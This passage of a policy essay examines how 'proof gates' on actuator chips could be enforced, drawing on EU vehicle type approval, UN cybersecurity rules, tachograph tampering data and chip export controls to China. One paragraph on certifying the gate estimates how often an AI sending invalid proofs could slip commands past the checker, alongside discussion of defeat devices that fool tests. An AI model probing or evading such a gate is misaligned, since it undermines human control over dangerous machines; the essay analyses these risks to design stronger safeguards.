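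Existing equipment would also be a problem for proof-gating. The ban is meant to reduce the government's dependence on certain suppliers, so it can succeed even if old machines keep their chips, but under proof-gating every ungated machine still in use is a gap. Factory equipment can last for decades, and if its owners could keep buying ungated spare parts, vendors would have a legal reason to keep making them, and some could end up in new machines. Waivers would have a similar effect.

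Purchasing rules and tariffs would do little to stop someone who wanted to build a dangerous machine. A drone builder who never sells to the government doesn't have to certify anything, and a 50% tariff adds five cents to the price of a ten-cent microcontroller.

A truthful declaration that a pump contains a gated microcontroller is also not enough, because the manufacturer could connect the motor to a different chip. An inspector would have to examine the finished machine to find out whether commands pass through the gate.

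## Vehicle type approval as control of the finished machine

Governments already examine some finished machines before letting people use them. In the European Union, a new car model needs type approval, the official certification of its design, before anyone can sell it. The approval authority has no control over the factories that made the car's chips and doesn't need any, because it can refuse the car wherever the chips came from. A proof-gating rule could work the same way.

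### From specification to recall

A company that wants to sell a new car in the EU designs it to meet a long list of technical rules and applies to the approval authority of one member country. An organisation appointed by the authority then tests a sample car. If it passes, the authority issues a certificate for the whole type, which other EU countries have to accept. The company can then build any number of cars of that type, and it gives each one a document stating that the car matches the approved design. *Type approval for vehicles*, from the German car industry association VDA, explains that the owner cannot register a car without approval.

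The authority later visits factories to check that production still matches the approved design. Governments also test cars already on sale or on the road, which is called market surveillance. EU law requires each country to do at least one such test a year for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered there. If EU countries register 12 million vehicles a year, that comes to about 300 tests. When a model fails, the authorities can order a recall or withdraw the approval.

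The EU strengthened these later checks after the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and clean their exhaust properly only during the test. The European cars had all passed type approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) cites an assessment that market surveillance was needed to complement approval. legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]*, which reproduces an official summary, connects the reform with such "defeat devices". A dishonest manufacturer could similarly cheat on a proof gate by sending commands through it only during the test.

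Testing one car can reveal a fault that every car of that type shares, but is unlikely to reveal one that only a few have. If 1% of a model's cars had no working gate, inspectors would have to test about 300 randomly chosen cars to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two United Nations regulations that entered into force in January 2021 extended type approval to cybersecurity and software updates. Many countries outside Europe, including Japan and South Korea, also use the UN system, and countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals under it.

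The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to show that it has a management system for finding security risks, testing its vehicles and responding to attacks, including after production of a model has ended. The approval authority certifies this system for up to three years. The carmaker must also show that each type of vehicle is secure by identifying the critical parts, assessing the risks to them, adding protection and testing that protection.

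For example, a carmaker might conclude that its brake controller would accept a forged message from elsewhere in the car. It could add a cryptographic check to the messages and record tests showing that the controller rejects forgeries. The authority would read the documents, then test a vehicle, focusing on the most serious risks. It normally checks the controls at each factory once every three years, but the carmaker must report on attacks and defences at least once a year.

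Regulation 155 requires "proportionate" protection, so each authority has to decide how much is enough. Carmakers could therefore apply in the most lenient country. To discourage that, the regulation requires an authority to show its methods to the others at least 14 days before it first grants an approval based on them, and to share each approval within 14 days of granting it.

Only carmakers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. They must manage risks from their suppliers, usually by putting security requirements into contracts. The authority can therefore deal with one company for each car instead of hundreds of parts makers. Many manufacturers in the 2024 BIS survey did not know which foundries had made their chips, but they can test how a brake controller behaves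 without this information.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates, which can change a car after the authority has approved it, and requires a management system for them. UL Solutions, a testing company, explains that the carmaker also assigns an identification number to the software relevant to the approval. According to the software company itemis, the carmaker must assess whether each update affects the approval, even if a workshop installs it by cable. A proof gate would need a similar rule, because loading a new safety specification could change what the machine is allowed to do.

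The Vehicle Certification Agency gives these dates for vehicles produced in large numbers for the EU:

| Date | Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | Regulation 156 (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | New types | New types, if the carmaker's updates change approved features |
| July 2024 | All new cars, vans, lorries and buses | Other new types |
| July 2026 | | New complete vehicles, if the carmaker's updates change approved features |
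| July 2029 | | New vehicles that a second company has completed |

Great Britain has applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. China does not use the UN approval system, but its own compulsory cybersecurity standard has applied to new types since January 2026. So a Chinese authority could also check for a gate at this stage if Beijing wanted one.

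### The models withdrawn in 2024

Regulation 155 made some allowance for older designs. If a carmaker could not have developed a type under the new management system, it could instead show that it had given security adequate attention. Several companies still stopped selling old models in the EU rather than redesign them.

*New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, 2024) reported that Volkswagen was dropping the Up, a small car, and the Transporter T6.1 van, and that Porsche was ending European sales of the petrol Macan, the Boxster and the Cayman. Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said that compliance would have required a completely new electronic architecture, which was too expensive. The company's van division said that the T6.1 was near the end of its run and that its successors were already on sale.

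Press reports named nine affected models, but S&P Global Mobility found the regulation responsible for only five: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. S&P's list omits both Volkswagens, even though Volkswagen blamed the cost of compliance. The two accounts may differ because the regulation probably just brought forward the end of some models.

S&P Global Mobility estimated that adapting an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. Spread over 20,000 cars, $1 million is $50 each, which alone would hardly justify dropping a popular model. The withdrawn models probably either cost much more to adapt or had few sales left.

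The withdrawals show that controlling access to a large market can make a manufacturer stop selling a non-compliant product there. But Porsche could keep selling the petrol Macan in Britain, which had not yet adopted the rule, according to Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*. Europeans who already owned one could also keep driving it.

### A certified recorder in every lorry

The digital tachograph resembles a proof gate more closely than anything in the cybersecurity regulations does. It is a sealed recorder with cryptographic keys that logs how long each driver has driven and rested. EU law makes tachographs compulsory in most lorries over 3.5 tonnes and in many buses. Officers use the records to enforce limits such as nine hours of driving a day (ten hours twice a week), but the device does not stop a driver who breaks the rules, as a gate would.

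Some owners have a strong reason to defeat the tachograph. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) estimated that staff made up 30 to 40% of a haulage company's operating costs, so a company could undercut its competitors by making drivers work too long.

The tachograph's main unit is in the cab and receives signals from a motion sensor when the vehicle is moving. Each driver inserts a personal chip card that stores a copy of the driver's record. Cryptographic keys let the unit recognise genuine cards and let officers check that the data are authentic. A European authority certifies the keys of national authorities, which certify the keys in cards and equipment. A manufacturer needs separate certificates for security, correct functioning and compatibility with other equipment, and then type approval, before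 it can sell a new tachograph.

An approved workshop installs the tachograph, links the sensor to the main unit, calibrates them and applies seals. It must inspect the system at least every two years. When digital tachographs arrived in 2006, authorities chose these workshops from those that had serviced the older analogue type, and tried to exclude the estimated 30% with a history of fraud. According to the European Commission's assessment, security is impossible without trustworthy workshops. It also found that the quality of seals varied widely between countries, and that the law had no procedure for replacing encryption as code-breaking improved.

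Officers check records at the roadside and at company offices. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counts 3.56 million vehicles checked at the roadside in 2021 and 2022. About six million vehicles had tachographs in 2010. If that number has not changed much, officers checked the average vehicle about once every three and a half years. Six countries failed to check the required 3% of drivers' working days. About 60,000 officers took part in the checks, but only 17,081 were trained to analyse digital tachographs, down from 20,058 two years earlier.

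### Replacing the old recorders

The EU has introduced several generations of tachograph. The "smart" tachograph adds satellite positioning and a short-range radio link, according to the Council of the European Union. The link can send certain data to enforcement officers while the lorry is moving, which helps them decide which vehicles to stop.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| May 2006 | Digital tachographs in new vehicles |
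| June 2019 | Smart tachographs in new vehicles |
| August 2023 | Second version of the smart tachograph in new vehicles |
| January 2025 | Second version in vehicles working abroad that still had an analogue or older digital model |
| August 2025 | Second version in vehicles working abroad that had the first smart model |
| July 2026 | Second version in vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes carrying goods abroad for payment |

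The first three deadlines applied only to new vehicles, so the change was slow. The European Commission put new registrations at about 400,000 a year, and at that rate replacing six million vehicles would take 15 years. According to the Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), 12% of the vehicles that officers checked in 2021 and 2022 still had analogue tachographs, 15 to 16 years after digital ones became compulsory in new vehicles.

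The same document puts the share of smart tachographs at only 2%, which is almost certainly too low. Ten countries reported none, and Lithuania blamed a technical error. Belgium reported 20%, which is closer to what three years of new registrations should produce. A government would need better records than these to know how many machines had gates.

The 2025 deadlines applied to vehicles already in use, which type approval usually does not cover. A lorry that never leaves its own country can keep its old tachograph. Governments could enforce the deadlines because lorries working abroad need number plates and use roads where officers can stop them. The member states still agreed on two months of leniency at the start, according to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2025).

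### How often people tamper with it

Nobody has measured the true rate of tampering in the whole fleet. The available figures come from roadside checks, and they count different things.

| Checks | What officers counted | Share of checks or vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2007–08 | All tachograph offences | About 3% |
| Britain, before 2011 | Fraud or manipulation | 10–20% |
| Europe, October 2020 | Manipulation, lorries only | 0.16% |
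| Europe, February 2021 | Manipulation of digital tachographs | 0.24% |
| EU, 2021–22 | Misuse or manipulation | At most 2.6% |
| Spain, February 2026 | Misuse, fraud or manipulation | 1.0% |

The European Commission received the British estimate informally. The 2020 and 2021 figures come from ROADPOL (2021), a network of traffic police forces. It reported 796 manipulated tachographs among about 329,000 lorries and buses in one week. The figure for 2021–22 assumes that no vehicle had more than one such offence. The Spanish figure comes from DGT's *Resultados campaña especial camiones y autobuses* (2026), which reports 257 cases among 26,189 vehicles.

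Much of the variation probably comes from definitions, since misuse includes offences that leave the equipment intact. Officers may also pick out suspicious vehicles, which would raise the rate, but they miss some tampering because parts of the system are hard to see at the roadside. The European Commission assumed in 2011 that 2% of the whole fleet broke the tachograph rules. It gave the number as 45,000 vehicles, although 2% of six million vehicles would be 120,000.

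The evidence suggests that most lorries have working tachographs, even though their owners could make money by cheating. This is good enough for road safety, where each accurate record helps, but it may not be for proof-gating. If one in 500 owners disabled the gate on a dangerous machine, 2,000 of every million such machines would have no working gate. Those owners would probably include the people most likely to misuse the machines.

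### Approval by origin

The United States also controls finished machines according to where their parts come from. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles, which exchange data by radio. It prohibits carmakers and importers from selling passenger vehicles with certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. The ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers under such control cannot sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

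Companies must declare that they comply, much as contractors will under the federal purchasing ban. No laboratory tests whether a part is safe, so the rule excludes a secure Chinese modem while allowing an insecure American one.

The hardware ban covers microcontrollers that help a car communicate. It excludes microcontrollers that only operate the brakes, as well as simple parts such as diodes. Proof-gating would need almost the opposite coverage, because it applies to chips that can command an actuator.

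The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies a similar idea to drones. In general, nobody may import or sell a radio transmitter in the United States unless its model has the FCC's authorization. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components, including flight controllers and motors, to a list of equipment that it will not authorize. In January 2026 it exempted some of them, including drones on a Pentagon list of approved models, until the start of 2027.

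The FCC could control new drones quickly this way because it already had an authorization system. But previously authorized models remained legal to import, sell and fly. The system also depends on radio law, so it is poorly suited to parts such as bare motors, which normally need no authorization. If the FCC required a proof gate, it could test a complete drone for one, but it could not easily control the parts someone might use to build another drone.

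### Machines that never need approval

Approval works best when a machine has to appear in public. A car needs a number plate, and the registration office can ask for its approval certificate. Someone who builds a car at home can get individual approval for it, but cannot legally drive it on public roads without some form of approval.

Drones are easier to hide, and the law gives more leeway to people who build their own. FCC rules let a person make up to five radio devices for personal use without authorization, as long as the devices aren't built from kits or sold. EU law requires new drones on the market to have a class mark for most ordinary uses, but exempts privately built ones. These exemptions are sensible for hobbyists. A proof-gating rule could abolish them, but regulators would still have to find the people who ignored it.

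Armies are a much bigger exception. EU type approval is optional for military vehicles, and the tachograph rules exempt vehicles that belong to the armed forces. A government would be reluctant to let a civilian authority inspect its weapons. Foreign authorities can't block missiles or drones that never enter their markets, so the factory that builds Russia's attack drones has no reason to apply for a certificate.

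Much industrial equipment is also not independently tested. For most machines sold in the EU, the manufacturer assesses the design and signs a declaration. Regulation 155 covers road vehicles and trailers but not tractors, which Regulation 156 does include. To bring pumps and factory valves into a system like type approval, governments would have to set up new authorities or greatly expand existing ones.

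### Certifying a proof gate

A government would first need a technical standard for the gate. Laboratories could then certify the chip and its proof checker once, as they do for tachographs, and manufacturers could use them in many machines. But under Regulation 155, authorities approve only complete vehicles. In May 2026, a UN working group set up a smaller group to develop ideas for approving components and separate technical units, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

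Testing alone would not be enough to certify the checker. If the checker rejects a million randomly chosen invalid proofs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it wrongly accepts no more than about three in a million. A gate that checks 1,000 commands a second makes 3.6 million checks an hour, so an AI that sent random invalid proofs might still get about 11 accepted in an hour. An attacker would look for weak points instead of choosing proofs at random. The laboratory should therefore require a formal proof that the checker is correct, which is realistic because a checker can be as short as Metamath's 300 lines of Python.

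The authority would then have to approve each type of machine that contains the gate. Its engineers would list every actuator that could cause serious harm, trace the wiring back from each, and confirm that no command could bypass the gate. They could send commands with no proof, an invalid proof, or a valid proof for a different machine. They would also need to repeat some tests under ordinary working conditions, in case the manufacturer had built in a defeat device.

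Chip vendors cannot install the right safety specification at the factory, but an approved workshop could load the one for each machine. The workshop could also link the gate cryptographically to the machine's motor controllers, as a tachograph workshop links the motion sensor to the main unit, so that the controllers would accept commands only from the gate. An owner could still replace both the gate and the motor controllers, so the machine would also need seals and later inspections.

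It would be impractical to inspect every machine with a motor as intensively as the EU inspects vehicles with tachographs. The EU has roughly one officer taking part in checks for every 100 of these vehicles, although many of the officers have other duties. At the same ratio, inspecting a billion machines would take ten million officers. A government would have to limit inspection to a short list of dangerous machines, perhaps large drones, self-driving vehicles and DNA synthesizers.

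Putting gates even in new machines would take years. Regulation 155 reached all new cars three and a half years after it entered into force, not counting the time spent writing the standard. Older machines would need a separate deadline for adding a gate, like the one for lorries working abroad, and many might not have room for one between their controller and their motors. The authority would also need power over manufacturers that had stopped making a model. Regulation 155 includes duties of this kind, but regulators have been asked to clarify the legal basis of these duties and which authority they concern, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

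Owners would have to bring their machines in for inspection, and many might not. In Spain, 32% of lorries on the road have no valid roadworthiness inspection, according to AECA-ITV's *El 32% de los camiones y el 28,7% de las furgonetas circulan* (2026). AECA-ITV represents the inspection companies, which would earn more if those lorries were inspected, but it cites official data. A gate could enforce its own inspections by blocking commands after its certificate expired, much like the "crypto drip" that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest for GPUs. It should do so only before the machine starts, because losing steering on a motorway would be more dangerous than driving with an expired certificate.

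## How long the controls held and why

Buyers usually got around controls on simple chips within months or a few years. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to ten controls. For the second question, it gives the time before buyers had a workable substitute, or an estimate where nobody has needed a substitute yet.

| Control | Gatekeepers | Time to a workable substitute | Can they see where the product goes? | Reach over equipment in use |
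|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 17 governments by the late 1980s | About 5 years for the Intel 8080 | Rarely | Spare parts |
| New chipmaking tools for China | Three governments | About 8 months for tools from other countries; none confirmed for immersion lithography | Mostly, if they service the tools | Parts and servicing |
| Used chipmaking tools | Many owners and dealers | None needed for most old tools, which remain legal | Rarely after a resale | Parts and servicing, but weak for old machines |
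| Design software | Three firms | Already available for mature nodes | Usually, unless the buyer uses an alias | Updates and expiring licences |
| Arm licences | One firm | Already available (RISC-V) | They can count chips but not trace them | None |
| Chips for Russia | Five firms with about 80% of microcontroller sales | Months, mostly for the same chips through intermediaries | Rarely beyond the first distributor | None |
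| Nexperia's packaging | One plant with 70% of capacity | Weeks with an approved second source, up to a year without | No | None |
| US federal purchasing ban | One government, as a buyer | Up to 4 years for some complex products, by an industry estimate | Poorly | None |
| US tariff on Chinese chips | One customs service | None needed if the chips arrive inside products | Only for loose chips | None |
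| EU vehicle type approval | National authorities | No legal substitute | Yes, through registration | Recalls, inspections and some replacement deadlines |

These times measure different things, because the Soviet Union had to make its own version of the 8080, while Russia mostly had to find new dealers for the same chips. A quick substitute may also be expensive or scarce, as many of Russia's were.

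Immersion lithography and type approval have held best. Immersion machines are extremely hard to build, while type approval can hold even when a car is easy to build, because the owner of an unapproved car cannot get a number plate for it.

### How quickly China reached each node

The next table shows when each process node first entered volume production anywhere and when it did at SMIC, China's largest foundry. The dates are approximate because companies define nodes and "volume production" differently.

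| Node | First anywhere | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 (Intel) | By early 2005 | At most 4 years |
| 90 nm | Late 2003 (Intel) | Second quarter of 2006 | About 2½ years |
| 65 nm | Late 2005 (Intel) | Third quarter of 2009 | Almost 4 years |
| 40 nm | November 2008 (TSMC) | Between late 2009 and early 2015 | 1 to 6 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 (TSMC) | Third quarter of 2015 | About 4 years |

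The 130-nanometre date is the latest that production could have begun. SMIC must have started by early 2005, because processes at 130 nanometres and below brought in 40.6% of its wafer revenue that year. The 40-nanometre date is the least certain. SMIC (2009) announced that it would offer the process, and *SMIC expects first 28nm revenue by year* (2015) shows that 40- and 45-nanometre chips made up 16% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2015. A share that large takes time to build, so production probably began around 2012, about four years after TSMC (2008) announced its own 40-nanometre process.

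A first product also comes well before large-scale production. SMIC described its first 28-nanometre revenue, in late 2015, as minor, and hoped it would reach a double-digit share a year later.

SMIC took about three or four years to close the gap at each node, and did not get much faster from one node to the next. By the end of 2015 a mainland company could make chips at all five nodes, which cover most microcontrollers, so any plan to deny China these processes is about 11 years too late.

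The gap at the leading edge has not closed in the same way. SMIC started volume production at 14 nanometres in November 2019, according to AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* (2019), four or five years after the leaders. TSMC began 5-nanometre production in 2020 and 2-nanometre production in the last quarter of 2025. SMIC's newest process, which it developed without EUV machines, still packs transistors much less densely than commercial 5-nanometre processes, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, so SMIC's lag at 5 nanometres is already more than six years.

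### Why lags close at older nodes

A newcomer can catch up with the leaders' experience at a node that has stopped changing. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) uses industry data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate learning-by-doing, the fall in costs as a manufacturer gains experience. The estimated learning rate is around 22%, which by the usual definition means that a chip's cost falls by 22% each time the manufacturer's total past output doubles.

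Suppose a leader has made 10 million wafers with a process and a newcomer has made one million. The leader is log₂10, or 3.3, doublings ahead, so the newcomer's costs are 1 / 0.78^3.3, or about 2.3 times as high. If each then makes a million wafers a year, after nine years their totals are 19 million and 10 million, and the newcomer's costs are only 26% higher. But if the leader moves to a new process every two or three years, the newcomer has to start learning again each time.

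This example probably understates how fast a newcomer catches up, because companies also learn from one another. Goldberg and colleagues found strong evidence that companies learn across borders, and suggest that they do so through shared customers and suppliers, foreign investment, research partnerships and engineers who change jobs. For example, SMIC developed its 28-nanometre process with the American company Qualcomm, whose phone processors were among the first chips made with it (SMIC, 2015).

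Old tools also get cheaper. Chipmakers commonly write off equipment over about five years, after which they can sell it for much less than they paid. This helps newcomers, but an established fab that has already paid for its tools can cut its prices, so a newcomer may need subsidies to survive.

Fewer companies manufacture chips at newer nodes because the costs are high. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on chip factories as a point of control, reproduces a 2012 chart that shows 20 manufacturers at 130 nanometres but only five at 22 or 20. The essay argues that the enormous cost of new fabs will keep the industry centralised. The industry has stayed centralised at the leading edge, but that does little to help control a node that 20 companies had already mastered.

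China's lags might have been longer without foreign help. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think China struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to Taiwan's and South Korea's because it had less access to American technology. A strict embargo might therefore delay a country's first chip industry by much more than four years, but it would be much less effective against a country whose engineers already run these processes.

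### What export controls do to imports and innovation

The effects of export controls are hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates them using a 2007 American rule on goods that could help China's military. Officials had planned to cover 77 product categories but removed 18 before the rule took effect. The study compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled products with firms that had imported only the removed ones. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, any difference that appeared after 2007 was due to the rule.

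Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361% among Chinese companies that had supplied these firms with similar products.

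The share of suppliers applying for such patents rose by only 4.4 percentage points, so that last figure is less dramatic than it looks. A patent also doesn't show that a product works or that anyone can make it cheaply. Officials chose the 18 categories to remove partly by considering whether other countries sold the same goods, so the two groups of importers may have differed in how easily they could find new suppliers. Liu and colleagues got supporting results when they matched similar firms in other ways.

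Other foreign suppliers played a much larger role after the recent controls on chips. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade figures for 32 product categories from 2017 to August 2024. It compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of other products and exports to other destinations, before and after four rounds of American controls.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
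|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the United States | No statistically significant effect |
| Chipmaking equipment from other countries | +66% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Chipmaking equipment from Japan | +65% |

The increase in equipment from other countries was worth about $11.45 billion a year and became clear after about eight months, which is the figure used in the comparison of controls. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that American chip exports fell about as much as they would have under a 4 to 7% export tax. This is a small effect for a policy meant to deny technology, but it is an average over broad trade categories that include many unrestricted chips.

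Chinese chipmakers may also have stockpiled some of the extra equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in late 2024, argues that they bought foreign machines early because they expected tighter controls. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. If chipmakers were stockpiling, part of the 66% was future demand brought forward, and imports would later fall.

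Individual companies can suffer much more than these trade figures suggest. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared the finances of Chinese firms on the US Entity List with those of similar firms that were not listed at the time. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, but had no significant effect on solvency.

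Only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data for this analysis. Albertson and colleagues also could not systematically see whether firms moved business to new companies not on the list. If many did, the fall in revenue exaggerates the damage to China's industry. The researchers also describe other research in which Chinese firms found new Chinese and non-American suppliers after losing American ones.

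Studies disagree on whether Chinese firms innovate more or less after being put on the U.S. Entity List. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies traded on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List increased both patent applications and research spending. Several other studies agree, but research using an international patent database found that firms on the list applied for fewer patents and that the quality of their patents fell. Some of the difference may come from Chinese subsidies that reward companies for filing patents, whether or not the inventions are valuable.

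### Do controls use up their own leverage?

Critics argue that a control gives its target a reason to replace the controlled product, and so weakens every later control. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that Chinese fabs would have kept buying better foreign tools if they had been free to, and rejects the common claim that China always pursued self-reliance in chips aggressively. It predicts that by 2028 half the tools in every new Chinese fab could be domestic, even without government support.

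According to CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Chinese fabs are replacing American toolmakers with suppliers from China and other countries. These lost sales could also weaken the American lead by leaving less money for research. There is little sign of that so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* studied 30 firms and found no effect on innovation.

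Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to replace foreign products anyway. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to an official Chinese roadmap from 2015, three years before the American action against ZTE that began the recent series of controls. The roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half of the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre processes by 2020, immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China advanced even faster in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls.

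If China was going to replace foreign tools anyway, delaying it does little harm and may be very valuable. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, argue that the controls have slowed China, though they warn that older equipment is helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware. Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* replies that a delay is not a strategic success if it ends with a stronger competitor.

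*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that performance gaps created by export controls last long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Hoover Institution review that found no "substantial evidence" that export controls significantly affected Soviet technology. But a temporary gap can matter if it covers the years when a government most needs it.

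Suppose that without controls, China would have its own immersion machines by 2035, and that controls imposed in 2023 bring this forward to 2030. The controls deny China new machines for seven years, but the United States and its allies lose the ability to threaten a cut-off between 2030 and 2035. People who agree on these dates could still disagree about the policy. Someone who expects AI to be decisive before 2030 would accept the trade-off, while someone worried about a war in 2032 might not.

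### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about some facts, especially whether controls make the substitute arrive sooner. China's official targets cannot settle this, because governments often miss targets. A rise in the Chinese share after 2022 does not prove that the controls caused it either, since subsidies and pressure to buy domestic products grew in the same period.

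Purchase records from individual fabs would better show why they switched to domestic tools. If the controls caused the switch, fabs that feared losing foreign tools should have switched earlier than similarly subsidized fabs without that fear, starting with the types of tools most at risk. If government policy was the main cause, the timing should follow subsidies and purchasing targets instead.

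The Chinese memory maker YMTC shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to replacing American technology. No significant American controls applied to YMTC yet, but it had seen what happened to ZTE. A comparison that counted YMTC as unaffected until the United States restricted it would miss the effect of its fear of similar treatment.

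Market share is also a poor measure of how good the substitutes are. A fab that uses a domestic etching machine under government pressure may get fewer working chips from each wafer. Much of the old leverage remains if most fabs would return to foreign tools as soon as they could, but it is gone if domestic tools produce similar yields at similar cost. Researchers would need confidential production data to find out which is true, and China's industry association has advised its members to be careful when speaking to foreigners.

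CSIS reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, Beijing urged companies not to buy American chips unless absolutely necessary. This suggests that lifting a control may not restore leverage, at least where the buyers' government wants to protect domestic suppliers. It is weaker evidence of what the companies would have chosen on their own.

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 9.6% in 2023, while another estimate put it at 15%. CSIS later reported large gains in 2024 and 2025, after the period covered by most of that study's evidence. Those gains favour the view that the controls sped up the replacement of foreign tools with Chinese ones.

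### Denying a product and setting a standard

A control that denies a product works only while the product is scarce. One new supplier can end the scarcity for everyone it is willing to serve, so the control has to hold against the most capable and least cooperative producer for as long as the danger lasts. This may be possible for the newest AI chips, because a buyer who gets today's chip in four years will still be behind, but not for a motor controller, which only has to be good enough to run the motor.

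A product standard can work even when chips are plentiful, because parts from any supplier can meet it. The spread of chipmaking weakens an embargo, which depends on scarcity, but it can make a standard cheaper to meet.

A standard works only if sellers want to enter the market it covers. Suppose a company earns $30 on each pump and a compliant redesign costs $325,000, the figure American regulators use for manufacturers under the federal purchasing ban. If the company sells 20,000 pumps a year in the regulated market, it earns $600,000 there and recovers the cost in about six and a half months. If it sells only 2,000 a year, it needs more than five years to recover the cost and may leave the market instead.

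The government must also be able to check for the feature it requires. Officers can inspect a lorry's tachograph, but inspectors usually cannot see where a chip was made, so the federal purchasing ban is much harder to enforce.

Standards can also lose their force. A company that dislikes a standard has little reason to build a new chip industry, and is more likely to cheat on the test, seek an exemption or sell somewhere else. In the 20 years since digital tachographs became compulsory in new EU lorries, hauliers who need one have found no legal way to avoid using it.
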